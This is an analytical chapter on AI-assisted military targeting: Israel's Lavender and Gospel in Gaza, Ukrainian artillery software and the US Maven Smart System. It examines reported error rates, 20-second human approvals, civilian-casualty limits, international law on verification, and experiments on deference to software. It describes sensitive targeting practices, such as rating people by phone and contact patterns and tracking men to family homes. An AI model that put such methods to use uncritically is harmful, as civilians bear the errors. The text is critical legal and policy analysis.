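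Many retellings list features that raise a person's rating, such as belonging to a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months, or moving house often. These examples come from a book that the commander of Unit 8200 published under a pen name in 2021. The book describes a machine like Lavender without naming it, so the examples are good evidence of how the commander thought about the problem but weaker evidence of what Lavender measures.

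Lavender made predictable mistakes. It sometimes marked police officers, civil defence workers, relatives of militants, people who shared a militant's name and nickname, and people using a militant's old phone. A source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender said the training data included employees of Gaza's Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not consider militants. If so, the program learned to treat some civilian communication patterns as suspicious. Another officer said it also marked some minors.

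The army located people on the list with surveillance systems that could link each resident to a family house, and with several programs that tracked thousands of people at once. One of these programs, "Where's Daddy?", alerted an officer when a tracked man entered his family's home, and the officer then marked the house for bombing. An officer called A. said the army preferred to attack people at home because it was easier. Fairly junior officers could choose whom to track. One said he had added about 1,200 names on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen.

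An alert could be hours out of date by the time a bomb fell. In one case an officer knew a man was home at 8 p.m., but the air force did not bomb the house until 3 a.m., after he had moved elsewhere with his family. Two other families with children were in the building. Three sources said they had witnessed a strike on a family's home when the intended target was not inside.

Software also estimated how many civilians a strike would kill. It took the number of people who had lived in a house before the war and reduced it by the share of the neighbourhood thought to have left. If half the neighbourhood had gone, the program counted a household of ten as five. But families who flee often crowd into other people's homes, and one source recalled bombing a house without knowing that several families were hiding there. The sources said the army had stopped watching houses to check the estimate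 because it wanted to save time.

Some of the officers defended the software. B. said he trusted a statistical method far more than the judgement of a soldier who had just lost a friend. Another argued that there was no time in wartime to investigate every junior militant, and accepted that this meant attacking some people by mistake.

### The reported numbers and who supplied them

The best-known figures on Lavender all come from Abraham's anonymous sources, but not all the sources gave all the figures.

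| Reported figure | What it describes | Who gave it |
|---|---|---|
| About 37,000 people | Suspected militants marked at the system's peak; the number moved with the threshold | Four sources |
| 10% errors | People in a sample of several hundred whose link to Hamas a manual check did not bear out | Several sources, including B. |
| 20 seconds | The time one officer spent on each marked person | B. |
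| 15 or 20 civilians | Deaths allowed in an attack on one junior militant in the first weeks | One source for each number |
| More than 100 civilians | Deaths allowed, on several occasions, in an attack on a senior commander | Several sources |

The sources said that the army approved sweeping use of Lavender about two weeks into the war because the sample check had shown 90% accuracy. Lavender had been only an auxiliary tool until then. After the approval, officers were to treat a marking almost as an order, without looking at the intelligence behind it.

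The error rate is less informative than it looks. It applies to the threshold in use at the time of the check, and a lower threshold would normally let in more mistakes. It also depends on what the checkers counted as belonging to Hamas, which one source called "a vague boundary". The checkers tested whether people in the sample had links to Hamas, but B. said that most of Lavender's mistakes arose when a militant gave his phone to a son, a brother or someone else. The check might well miss that error, because the person listed could be a militant even if someone else was carrying his phone.

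Officers used the 20 seconds to check whether the person was a man, which they could usually tell from the voice. The army assumed that a woman on the list was a mistake, since the armed groups have no women in their military wings. B. said that he did dozens of these checks a day and "had zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". Other sources agreed that this was the only check on the identification of junior targets, but only B. said how long it took. An assessment of civilian harm still followed, so a strike received more than 20 seconds of human attention.

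The civilian limits have the strongest outside support of these figures. *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024), an investigation by Kingsley and colleagues for The New York Times, reported that at 1 p.m. on 7 October 2023 the military leadership issued an order allowing mid-ranking officers to endanger up to 20 civilians in each air strike. Previously, officers could risk killing up to five civilians, and in rare cases ten, according to The Jerusalem Post's summary of the findings. The reporters interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials, including more than 25 who had helped to select and vet targets, according to Country News. The military acknowledged to the newspaper that its rules had changed after the 7 October attack but said that its methods were lawful. The London monitoring group Airwars, whose data the newspaper used,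 documented 136 strikes that each killed at least 15 people.

That order covered air strikes generally, no matter how the army had found the target. Officers could have applied it to a list compiled entirely by hand, although they would have run out of names much sooner.

It is also uncertain how long the practice lasted, because the sources' accounts are hard to reconcile. An officer called E. told Abraham that the mass bombing of junior militants took place only in the first week or two and stopped mainly to save bombs. Other sources said that the army did not approve the full use of Lavender until about two weeks into the war, and one said that a few weeks later, when ground troops were already in Gaza, the tracking list grew to include everyone Lavender had marked. The sources agreed that by April 2024 the army had stopped generating large numbers of junior targets for attacks on homes,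 partly because of American pressure. By then, most homes in Gaza were damaged or destroyed and almost everyone had been displaced, which made the databases much less useful.

### The military's reply

In April 2024, the IDF responded to the Lavender investigation in a statement to The Guardian, which had received the officers' accounts from +972. It said the supposed system was "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources and "not a list of confirmed military operatives eligible to attack". It denied using any AI that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether a person is one. It said analysts had to verify independently that each target met the legal definition, and commanders had to weigh the expected military advantage against civilian harm in every case. It also rejected "outright" the claim that it had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people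 in their homes.

The IDF (2024) made its case most fully in *The IDF's Use of Data Technologies in Intelligence Processing*, a statement published on 18 June and last updated on 19 October 2026. It rejected as "completely false" press claims that the Gospel and Lavender autonomously select targets and that the military uses them for unlawful strikes. In the procedure it described, a trained and authorised analyst identifies the target, and an authorised intelligence officer must approve the identification. Other specialists then contribute their assessments, and an operational commander decides whether to strike after considering the legal, humanitarian, operational and policy aspects. The procedure also requires feasible precautions and a proportionality assessment before each strike.

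The IDF described a modest role for each program. It said the Gospel combines separate datasets and suggests physical objects that an analyst might investigate for a link to an armed group. The analyst must examine the basis of the suggestion, and may consult further sources, before treating the object as a military objective. The IDF called Lavender a "general-purpose database" that organises and connects existing information about members of armed groups, and said staff regularly update and verify it. By its account, neither program may be the sole basis for choosing a target, and neither orders strikes or produces intelligence that an analyst could not have found otherwise. The military argued that both tools make analysis more precise and reduce errors, and that it needs them because Hamas has tens of thousands of fighters and hides its assets among civilians. In the question-and-answer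 part of the current version, it says again that people identify the targets and an authorised commander makes the final decision.

Both sides agree that the Gospel and Lavender exist, that the army used them in its work on targets in Gaza, and that a person formally approved each attack. By either side's account, neither program is an autonomous weapon under the usual definitions.

The IDF mostly described what its procedures require, while Abraham's sources described what they did in a few chaotic weeks. Both descriptions could be accurate if officers under pressure neglected a demanding procedure. But the sources also said that the army gave them permission to skip the checks, which contradicts the military's account. Figures for how long analysts spend on a target and how often they reject one would help settle the disagreement, but the IDF gave none.

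The military denies using AI to predict who is a militant, but this is hard to reconcile with what Yoav told the conference in 2023. A method that calculates features for each person, ranks the results and applies a threshold is a way of predicting who is a militant. Abraham, who obtained footage of the lecture and its slides, reported that the machine rated Palestinians by their similarity to known Hamas members. Yoav also said that "people of flesh and blood" take the decisions. The military may mean that Lavender is a different program from the one in the lecture, or that a ranking does not count as identification until an analyst confirms it. It explained neither point in its two statements.

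The Israeli military also changed how it described the Gospel. In November 2023 it advertised automatic tools that produce targets quickly. By June 2024 it was describing a program that suggests where analysts should focus their research, and it insisted that the tools could not "generate targets on their own".

A ceiling of 20 civilian deaths is compatible with the claim that commanders assess every strike, since they could weigh each case below the ceiling. But Abraham's sources said that no one did this for junior targets, and A. said that in practice "the principle of proportionality did not exist".

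### Later investigations and the companies involved

A Washington Post investigation in December 2024 described the Gospel's contribution more directly. When Israel's bank of targets ran low early in the war, the military used the program to generate hundreds of new ones quickly, and two people familiar with the operation said this allowed the bombing to continue without a pause, according to Ynet. The investigation also described a debate among senior officers about the quality of intelligence from AI and whether it received enough scrutiny, The Jerusalem Post reported. In a response carried by NZ Herald, the military said its tools had "minimised collateral damage and raised the accuracy of the human-led process", and an intelligence official said an officer must sign off on every recommendation.

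This supports the claim that software sustained the pace of the bombing, and it is based on different reporting from +972's. It does not confirm the 20-second check or the sample with a 10% error rate. The officers Abraham interviewed are still the source for both.

Israel's use of AI had meanwhile spread to other tasks. Nine Israeli and American officials told The New York Times that the military had used AI to match blurred faces to identities, compile lists of possible air strike targets, and analyse Arabic text messages and social media posts, according to Ynet's 2025 article *How IDF's Unit 8200 leverages AI to enhance targeted strikes, locate hostages*. The military replied that professional staff play an integral part in the intelligence process whenever it uses such technology, The Jerusalem Post reported.

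The Arabic text analysis relied on a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Unit 8200 trained it on phone conversations and text messages intercepted in the Palestinian territories, according to StrategyPage's *Information Warfare* (2025). The unit wanted a tool that could answer questions about the people it was monitoring, and it sped up the work after October 2023. Such a tool could influence a nomination earlier than Lavender does, by summarising the evidence that an analyst reads. An analyst who relied on the summary would be using one program's output to check another's. There is no public evidence that this has led to a particular strike.

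In 2026 the Israeli newspaper Haaretz, citing internal military documents, reported that Israeli surveillance and attack drones had carried software called Server in the Sky over Gaza. It analyses video on board, detects and classifies targets, and selects what to send to forces on the ground. The software resembles Ukraine's video-scanning software more than Lavender because it works from camera footage.

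The military depends on foreign companies for some of its computing, which gives those companies some influence. On 25 September 2025 +972 Magazine reported that Microsoft had cut off cloud services to Unit 8200, after the magazine revealed that the military was storing millions of Palestinians' intercepted phone calls on Microsoft's servers. The decision was about surveillance data, but software that rates people by their contacts also relies on such data.

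Google documents show employees pressing for the Israeli military to have more access to the company's AI, with one warning that the military would otherwise turn to Amazon, according to a Washington Post report quoted by Common Dreams. In November 2024 an employee requested access to Google's Gemini models for the military, which wanted an AI assistant to process documents and audio. The Google documents concern general-purpose tools and do not show the company's models choosing targets.

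### How many deaths can be traced to the software

No one has published a count of the people killed because the Gospel or Lavender nominated a target. Gaza's Hamas-run authorities reported about 14,800 deaths by the ceasefire of late November 2023, including about 6,000 children and 4,000 women. +972 Magazine noted that these totals were close to Israeli estimates. The Israeli army thought at the time that it had killed between 1,000 and 3,000 armed militants. None of these figures separates deaths in strikes that began with a software nomination from other deaths.

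Abraham wrote that, according to his sources, Lavender's decisions led to thousands of deaths, most of them women, children or others not involved in the fighting. That is plausible if the army bombed marked men at home on the scale that the officers described. It is also consistent with United Nations figures, which show that 6,120 of those killed in the first month belonged to 1,340 families. But a family may have been killed because Lavender marked a relative, the Gospel proposed the building, an analyst found a target by older methods, or they lived near something else that the army was attacking.

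The strikes that the officers discussed by name do not settle the question either, because they targeted senior commanders, whom intelligence staff still researched individually. One target was Ayman Nofal of Hamas's Central Gaza Brigade, and a source said that the army authorised about 300 civilian deaths in the attack on him. Lavender's distinctive contribution was finding junior men, and the officers did not name a strike on any of them.

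The army itself may not have the number. In earlier wars, it checked after an assassination whether the target had died and how many civilians had also been killed, partly by listening to relatives' phone calls. Abraham's sources said the army dropped this check for junior militants marked with AI, again to save time, and received only a report on whether the building had been destroyed. The New York Times also found that the military often failed to review civilian harm after strikes, according to The Jerusalem Post. The IDF says it examines and investigates "exceptional incidents".

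Outside investigators have little evidence of how the Israeli military used these tools. Human Rights Watch (2024) drew on official statements, press reports, interviews and material that the military had put online, apparently by mistake, including personal data about Gaza's residents. But it wrote in an accompanying statement, *Gaza*, that it had not been possible to document when and where the military was using the tools, or how far it combined them with other intelligence. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* concluded that no one can fully judge the reported claims without access to the systems. To connect a death to Lavender, an investigator would need records that only the Israeli military would hold, if they exist: the person's rating, the threshold in force that day, who approved the target and the report on the strike.

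## Whether a brief human approval amounts to human control

The officer who told Abraham that he spent 20 seconds on each person Lavender marked had the formal power to reject any of them. Critics have argued since 2024 that such approvals in practice leave the decision to the software.

### Who selects the target

The Geneva draft of June 2026 covers weapons that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator's intervention, but states have not agreed on what "identify" and "select" mean. Sari found at least five senses of "identify" in their debates: detecting that something is present, confirming that it is the intended target, matching it against a stored profile, drawing up the profile in advance, and deciding that it is legally a military objective.

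According to Abraham, Lavender did the matching and also helped draw up the profile, because it learned from training data. People still made the legal decision.

In its narrow sense, "select" means committing to attack one target rather than another, or none. The International Criminal Court used the word this way when it described directing an attack as "selecting the intended target and deciding on the attack". In this sense, the officer who approves a name selects it. The wide sense, which Sari favours, also includes identifying candidates and every choice to keep or drop them. In that sense, a program that reduces 2.3 million residents to about 37,000 names has done most of the selecting before an officer sees any of them.

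The table applies both meanings to the Gospel, Lavender and a Ukrainian artillery network consisting of Delta, the Avengers video scanner and a fire-control program such as Kropyva.

| | The Gospel | Lavender | Ukrainian artillery network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who proposes the target | The program suggests a building | The program gives a person a rating above a threshold that people set | A drone operator, or Avengers when it flags a vehicle |
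| Who can reject it | An analyst, then a commander | An officer, then a commander | The person checking the footage, then whoever orders fire |
| Who attacks | Usually an air crew | Usually an air crew | A gun crew |
| Who selects, narrowly | People | People | People |
| Who selects, widely | The program and people | Mostly the program, if Abraham's sources are right | Mostly people |
| Autonomous weapon? | No | No | No |

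The last row is the same throughout because a separate crew carries out the attack in every case, so none of the software "engages" anything, however "select" is defined.

The June draft also excludes a system when the people planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack determine "the specific target or group of targets". In March the verb was "chooses". Neither wording settles whether an officer who accepts a name without looking at the evidence has determined or chosen the target. Advocates of a broader definition objected that if selection means only final approval, a person who rubber-stamps a machine's proposals would keep the system outside the definition. Sari calls the concern valid and offers the wide meaning of selection as the remedy. That would help with a weapon that finds its own targets and waits for a person's approval, but not with a program that sends names to a separate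 air force.

The words "without intervention" would exclude Lavender, a tracking program and an aircraft even on the bolder reading that they form a single system. Officers passed the information from one to the next, and an air crew released the bomb. A lawyer could argue for that reading because the draft describes a weapon together with "functionally integrated technological components", and Sari accepts that the autonomous functions may lie in the parts that are not weapons.

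The Ukrainian column supports a common objection to the critics, that "AI" lumps very different systems together. Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, offers a more useful distinction. Some software detects the feature that makes someone or something a lawful target, such as carrying ammunition for an armed group. Other software relies on proxies, features that tend to go along with being a target but don't themselves make anyone a target, such as changing phones often. A uniform is also a proxy, but in a conventional war it is so reliable that soldiers can nearly always trust it.

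The length of an approval means little without knowing what evidence the approver had. A few seconds may be enough to check drone video of a howitzer, because the feature that makes it a target is visible. Looking for longer at a name, a rating and a recorded voice would not help much. The critics' case is therefore much stronger against Lavender than against Delta.

### When the approver changes nothing

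Blanchard and Bruun write that, at worst, armies can use decision-support systems as "de facto" autonomous weapons, with an operator who passively approves whatever the software recommends. Their example of the Patriot air-defence system, which has manual and auto-fire modes, shows that the classification can depend on use. The crew's settings, orders and rules of engagement determine whether the Patriot is a decision-support system or an autonomous weapon at a given moment.

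Their example can be extended to a crew in manual mode that presses the button every time the system recommends it. The battery will fire at the same aircraft as in auto-fire mode, only slightly later. In law and policy, a human decides before each launch, but the decision has no effect on what the battery shoots at.

This suggests testing whether the list of attacks would change without the approver. If the officer never refuses a nomination, it would stay the same. If the officer refuses one in ten and most of those nominations were mistakes, the approval step is preventing mistaken attacks. An army could apply the test to its own records by counting refusals and checking a sample of them. The Israeli military has published no such figures, so outsiders cannot apply it to the Gospel or Lavender.

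The comparison with the Patriot is limited because the Patriot's software is connected to a launcher, while several people and often several hours separated Lavender's output from a bomb. Blanchard and Bruun mention experimental programmes that, like the Patriot, link decision support to fire control, so that the software can cue a weapon automatically for its user. In *The risks and inefficacies of AI systems in military targeting support*, Viveros Álvarez (2024) warns that speed and scale can reduce human control to "merely pressing a button". That description is too simple for Gaza, where an assessment of civilian harm still followed the approval and an air crew carried out the strike.

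But extra people help only if they check what may be wrong. In Abraham's account, the staff who estimated civilian deaths did not recheck whether the target was a militant, and an air crew would have had no way to tell, so a mistaken identification could get past all of them. If his sources are right, the functional claim holds for identifying junior militants but not for the strike as a whole, since people still chose the bomb, the time and the number of civilians they would risk. If the military's account is right, and an analyst independently verified each identification before a second officer approved it, the claim fails for identification too.

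Blanchard and Bruun take a middle position on the Gospel. They note that people formally authorised the strikes, but that the system was reportedly geared towards moving quickly, and with little friction, from recommendation to attack. They think that without well-designed controls, such a system could end up automating the decision in practice. The controls they have in mind include rules on who may authorise its use and fixed points at which staff must verify its output.

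### A worked example of what reviewers can catch

How much an approval achieves depends partly on arithmetic. Let N be the number of nominations, e the share of them that are wrong, and s the share of the wrong ones that reviewers catch. Wolf calls s the "detection rate". The number of wrong nominations that people approve is then

N × e × (1 − s).

The illustrative example below takes N = 37,000 and e = 10% from accounts of Lavender in Gaza, but the values of s are invented because nobody has published a real one. The right-hand column shows what would happen if the army lowered the threshold and the error rate rose to 20%, with the number of names kept the same for simplicity.

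| Wrong nominations that reviewers catch | Wrong approvals at 10% error | Wrong approvals at 20% error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,700 | 7,400 |
| A quarter | 2,775 | 5,550 |
| Half | 1,850 | 3,700 |
| Nine in ten | 370 | 740 |

If one target list contains twice as many mistakes as another, reviewers who catch half the mistakes on it still approve as many wrong targets as reviewers who catch none on the other. Whoever sets the threshold for listing targets can therefore cancel the benefit of review by loosening that threshold, without changing the review procedure.

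Reviewing 37,000 names takes about 206 hours at 20 seconds each and 18,500 hours at 30 minutes each. Twenty officers working ten hours a day would finish the short review early on the second day and the long one after about three months. If the long review caught half the mistakes and the short one none, avoiding each wrong approval would take about ten extra hours of work.

An army can also nominate fewer people. In the 206 hours the short review takes, the same officers could spend half an hour on each of about 410 names.

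The example assumes that officers review every name once, that the error rate found in a sample holds for the whole list, and that reviewers never reject a correct nomination. The last assumption is generous because, as Wolf points out, reviewers also let real targets go, which is a disadvantage for the army. More importantly, nobody knows how many of the marked people the army approved or attacked, so 3,700 is not an estimate of how many people Israel killed by mistake. The formula also leaves out family members and neighbours who die in a strike, whether or not the target was the right one.

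The real value of s depends on what reviewers know. Wolf describes two ways of catching a mistake. A reviewer can look at some of the program's data and ask whether the result is plausible, which takes time, training and an understandable program. Or the reviewer can check information that the program has not used. Checking that Lavender's targets were men is an example of the second way, and would catch cases where a militant's wife now uses his phone. But in most of the mistakes that Abraham's sources described, the voice on the phone could easily still be male, so the check probably caught few of them.

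The check also did not strengthen the case for attacking the men who passed it. According to the American *Law of War Manual*, which Sari cites, being a male of military age does not by itself justify an attack.

A program can also seem very accurate when many names on its list are wrong. If 3,700 of the 37,000 people Lavender marked were civilians, one name in ten on its list would have been wrong, but it would still have been right about 99.8% of Gaza's civilians. The two figures differ so much because civilians far outnumber militants, and the same would happen with any program that screened a whole population for a small group.

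As defenders of the software point out, people make mistakes without it. During the Kosovo war in 1999, NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after mistaking it for another building. Wolf also sees no intrinsic reason for software to produce more false targets than people do. But a longer list can contain more errors even if its error rate is lower. If analysts working by hand nominated 100 people and got 30 of them wrong, their error rate would be three times Lavender's reported one, yet they would have made 30 mistakes rather than 3,700. An army may have good reasons for wanting the longer list, but it cannot justify the list by the error rate alone.

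### Experiments on deference to software

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over one's own judgement, would lower the share of mistakes that reviewers catch. Viveros Álvarez argues that soldiers under time pressure typically prefer action to inaction and so do not check the output thoroughly. The argument is plausible, but it comes from an opinion piece that offers no data, and experimental results are more mixed.

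For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Horowitz and Kahn gave 9,000 adults in nine countries an identification task in a national-security setting. Participants received advice from a human or an AI, described as more or less competent. Those with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most. The difficulty of the task and the description of the adviser also affected the results. If the pattern holds for soldiers, a short introduction to a program could leave them worse at checking it than no training would.

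*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman, Clingo and colleagues, 2024) tested a decision closer to the one at issue. In two experiments that simulated drone strikes, more than 500 participants briefly saw pictures of enemies and civilians, judged whether a target was an enemy or a civilian, and then heard a robot agree or disagree before deciding whether to fire. The robot's responses were random. When it disagreed, participants usually changed their minds, and their accuracy fell from roughly 70% to roughly 50%, no better than guessing.

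These results show that people can defer to a machine even when deciding on a simulated killing, but they cannot be used to estimate s, because the participants were members of the public and students, not intelligence officers, and no lives depended on their answers. The second study also used pictures that were deliberately hard to judge.

The problem in Gaza is harder to solve than a bias because, unlike a random adviser, a program that is right nine times out of ten deserves quite a lot of trust. An officer who has only a name and a voice to go on, and who wants to be right as often as possible, should accept nearly every nomination, because any refusal is more likely to be wrong than right. Telling the officer to be more sceptical would achieve little. To find the one bad name in ten, the officer needs evidence that distinguishes it from the other nine, and time to read the evidence.

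The precautions against automation bias that Wolf lists include the selection and training of operators, their working hours and the time they have for each target. Somebody decides all of these before the review begins.

### What the law requires of the people who approve

Sari divides the duty to verify a target under Article 57 of Additional Protocol I into four tasks: gathering information, judging how reliable it is, classifying the target under the law, and confirming that the person or object about to be attacked is the one that was verified.

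In the reported use of Lavender, the program analysed surveillance information, commanders had classified the militants as a group, and tracking software indicated when a particular man was at home. It is hard to see who judged whether the evidence against him was reliable. The sample check tested the program in general. Sari argues that the duty to verify applies to the specific person or object, so finding that most people on a list are militants does not verify any one of them.

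Software can check one source against another, as the Gospel reportedly does. Sari, citing a 2026 article by Jessica Dorsey and Marta Bo, gives the example of confirming that a flagged phone is at a particular address. The match is useful, but it cannot show who is holding the phone or whether its owner is a militant. Sari also cites the article on automation bias and the limits of such corroboration.

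The duty continues until the attack. The Danish and Norwegian military manuals state explicitly that putting someone on an approved list does not discharge it, and that forces must keep reassessing the target. If anyone could feasibly have checked again, the reported strike on a house that the target had already left is hard to reconcile with this duty.

#### How certain the attacker must be

States disagree about how much doubt should rule out an attack. According to Sari, Norway allows an attack if the target is more likely than not to be lawful, and France and Spain require "reasonable certainty". The United Kingdom gives the benefit of the doubt only where the doubt is substantial. The United States requires a good-faith belief based on more than speculation. A list that is 90% accurate would appear to pass the Norwegian test easily.

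But that figure is an average. Imagine a list of 30,000 people with high ratings, 95% of whom are militants. If an officer lowers the threshold to add 7,000 more people, of whom only 70% are militants, the whole list is still about 90% accurate. If the officer lowers it further, half or more of the last names added may be wrong while the average still looks respectable. An army that knew only the average could not tell whether it met even the most lenient standard for the people near the threshold.

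Sari thinks it is a mistake to look for one fixed standard of certainty, because the certainty needed depends on the military advantage of the attack and the danger of getting the target wrong. On this view, an attack on a junior militant at home with his family should require more checking than an attack on a senior commander, because it offers little advantage and puts many people at risk if the identification is wrong. Abraham's sources said the reverse happened, with intelligence staff still researching senior commanders one by one while junior militants got only the 20-second check.

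#### What counts as feasible

Wolf uses the reports about Lavender as an illustration, without accepting them as accurate, and concludes that the duty to verify applies at every stage where a mistake could occur. People decide which groups are lawful targets, choose a method for sorting individuals and the features it relies on, apply the method, and then identify and locate the person. Careful work at one stage does not excuse carelessness at another. Wolf gives the example of an air force that thoroughly investigates whether a factory is a military objective, then bombs from so high that its pilots hit a similar civilian factory.

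In deciding which precautions are feasible, armies may take into account military disadvantages such as delay, extra staff and targets that escape. Wolf considers a precaution feasible if its benefit to civilians outweighs those disadvantages. The first step is therefore to measure how often the software is wrong, because otherwise nobody can estimate what a further precaution would achieve. Halving the errors saves far more people when two nominations in ten are wrong than when one in a hundred is. If the error rate is extremely high and reviewers do not correct the errors, using the method may amount to an indiscriminate attack, which the law prohibits outright.

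The choice of threshold involves the same trade-off. In one of Wolf's examples, a strict threshold produces a list that is 99% correct but misses half of the real targets. A looser one includes more real targets but also more civilians. The commander has to quantify and balance both effects. According to B., officers in Gaza instead lowered the threshold on days when they were short of targets. A shortage of targets may be a military consideration, but it isn't evidence that the people added to the list are militants.

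In the worked example, avoiding each wrong approval takes ten hours of staff work. That is a lot of time in a war, and Wolf does not say how to weigh hours against lives. But an army that could have attacked fewer people in their homes would find it hard to argue that it could not spend half an hour on each person. Ukrainian gunners under fire from a howitzer have a much stronger case that they cannot wait.

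#### Whether a machine may do the verifying

The ICRC holds that decisions about the lawfulness of an attack "cannot be delegated to machine processes", although machines may carry out technical tasks. Sari disagrees, arguing that Article 57 places the duty on those who plan or decide upon an attack but does not prohibit them from using machines to fulfil it. He also argues that the technical and legal parts of verification are hard to separate, because a program that matches sensor data to a profile is already gathering information and assessing its reliability. Sari adds that if every legal assessment had to come from a human, no autonomous weapon could be lawful, a position that neither the ICRC nor most states hold.

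Sari's reasoning about autonomous weapons also applies to software that nominates targets. If it is right, a brief approval could be lawful when the software itself verifies targets well enough, and a long one could be unlawful when the reviewer has poor evidence, so human control and legality would be separate questions. This does not excuse the reported practice in Gaza, because Sari also argues that the duty to do everything feasible to verify a target requires people to take part when they can feasibly verify it with more confidence than a machine. An analyst who looked at the intelligence on each man would probably have caught some of the mistakes, as the sample check did.

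Legal responsibility gives the approver every reason to check, which is another reply to the critics, but it gives an officer neither more time nor more evidence. States agree that responsibility rests with people and cannot pass to a machine, as Blanchard and Bruun note, but it may rest mainly with someone other than the approver. The British manual, which Sari cites, places the duty to take precautions on anyone with discretion over how an attack is carried out, from commanders-in-chief to individual soldiers. An officer instructed to treat a marking almost as an order has very little discretion, while the people who gave that instruction and set the threshold had a great deal.

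Proving responsibility could be difficult. Blanchard and Bruun warn that when armies use AI early in the targeting process, it can be hard to reconstruct how they decided to use force. A signature shows who gave the approval, but not what evidence the software used or who decided that a given rating was enough.

### Software or permissive orders

Assaad and Dorsey (2025), in *Designing Lawful Military AI*, partly support the view that the commanders' orders, rather than the software, may explain the deaths in Gaza. They write that the Gospel and Lavender could in principle pass the legal review that Article 36 requires for new weapons, and that the difficulty lies less in the design of such systems than in how armies use them. But they also blame technical inaccuracy, and companies and armies that develop military AI quickly and skimp on testing.

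The formula above counts only victims whom the army wrongly took for militants. It leaves out civilians who died because they were near a target, whether or not the target was a militant. Orders on acceptable civilian harm govern this second group, which may well be much larger.

If one name in ten were wrong on a hypothetical list of 1,000 junior militants, perfect review would spare 100 people. But if the army attacked everyone on the list, a limit of 15 civilian deaths per strike would permit up to 15,000 bystander deaths. Many strikes would kill fewer people or none, so this figure is not a forecast. Even so, a flawless program with a conscientious reviewer would do little to protect most of the people at risk as long as the order stood.

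The objection is therefore largely right about bystanders. But orders alone do not explain the number of strikes. The order let the army kill more people in each strike, lawfully in its view, and the software made more strikes possible under that order. Even without Lavender, though, the air force could have found other things to bomb, as it did with tower blocks.

The order and the software were also connected. If Abraham's sources are right, commanders chose the brief approval, just as they chose the limits on civilian casualties. Blaming policy identifies who was responsible for the lack of checking, but it isn't evidence that the checking was adequate.

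The same reasoning applies to the claim, which is true, that good software can reduce civilian harm. Assaad and Dorsey think that properly constrained AI could improve humanitarian outcomes, and Blanchard and Bruun note that sorting intelligence with software can free analysts to think harder about what the intelligence means. Sari adds that a program that holds back whenever its confidence falls below a set level applies the legal presumption that a person whose status is in doubt is a civilian. An army could set that level high, show reviewers the evidence, and let them spend the hours saved by the software on review.

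According to accounts from Gaza, the army spent the time the software saved on more targets. Another commander could use the same program to make a shorter, better list of targets, but neither the Geneva draft nor the American directive on autonomous weapons would require this.

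## Project Maven and the war on Iran, 2017 to 2026

The American armed forces used targeting software called the Maven Smart System to plan and carry out strikes on Iran in 2026. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to label objects in drone video. American drones over Iraq and Afghanistan had recorded more footage than analysts could watch, and some of it was never viewed, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* Computer vision, the kind of AI that recognises objects in images, could go through the video first and mark vehicles and people for analysts to check.

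Google was an early partner in Project Maven. In 2018 more than 3,000 of its employees signed a letter opposing the work, Democracy Now! reported. "We believe that Google should not be in the business of war," they wrote, and the company withdrew.

The diplomats in Geneva were discussing autonomous weapons. Software that labels video is not an autonomous weapon, but the Google employees objected to it because it helped an army to fight. Their protest ended Google's involvement but did not stop the project. Palantir took over as the main industry partner soon afterwards, and by May 2025 the ceiling on its contract had passed $1 billion.

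### What Maven does at each step

The Pentagon still uses the name Project Maven for the whole programme, including the image-recognition models. The Maven Smart System (hereafter "Maven") is the platform officers use to view the results and act on them. In 2024 the version at Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources. Maven had more than 20,000 users in May 2025, and CSIS estimates that it now has about 80,000.

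CSIS pieced together most of the steps below from Pentagon demonstrations, Palantir documents and a book by the journalist Katrina Manson. The description of how Maven suggests and ranks targets comes from The Washington Post's reporting on the Iran war, as summarised by the Ukrainian news site Hvylya.

| Step | What the software does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Finding targets | Combines drone video, satellite images, radar and intercepted signals on one map, and draws a yellow box around each object it detects | Check the labels |
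| Listing targets | Reportedly suggests targets, gives their coordinates and ranks them by importance | Decide which to attack |
| Choosing the means | Proposes and ranks available aircraft or other weapons by time to strike, distance and fuel | Pick one |
| Attack | Lets the user order the strike from the same screen | Give the order and carry it out |
| Assessment | Shows surveillance of the site afterwards | Judge the result |

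Ukrainian forces spread this work over several programs. The Americans once did too. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said in March 2026 that the work used to take eight or nine systems, with people moving detections between them. Maven therefore comes closer than the Gospel or Lavender to the arrangement Blanchard and Bruun describe, in which the software that recommends a target is also linked to the weapon. A user still has to order the strike, which keeps Maven outside the American definition of an autonomous weapon. But as with Ukraine's Delta, reducing the number of handoffs gives other people less chance to notice a mistake.

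The platform also includes large language models. Anthropic's Claude was the first model from a leading AI company to run on the Pentagon's classified networks, through a partnership that Palantir announced in November 2024. Analysts can use such a model to query the data in ordinary language, look for patterns across thousands of detections and ask for possible courses of action.

### How much staff and time it saves

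In exercises that the army's 18th Airborne Corps held in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell from the Iraq war that had relied on more than 2,000, according to an assessment quoted by CSIS. However, targeting errors in an exercise don't kill anyone, as they can in a war.

An unnamed official also told Manson that computer vision had made targeting ten times faster and that language models had added a fivefold gain. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, said analysts used to spend 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it. If so, software that collects the data could give them much more time for analysis.

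Armies probably do not use the time this way. In October 2026 Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, said that planning 1,000 strikes in a day once took 50 people two weeks and that one person can now do it in four hours (Stan, 2026, *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*). By his figures, and assuming a 40-hour week, the work per strike fell from four hours to about 14 seconds.

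Those 14 seconds are not directly comparable with the 20 seconds that an Israeli officer reportedly spent on each name from Lavender, because planning a strike is different from verifying its target, which other people may have done separately. Sankar also has a product to sell. But a planner who spends a few seconds on a strike, rather than hours, has almost no chance of noticing that the target looks wrong.

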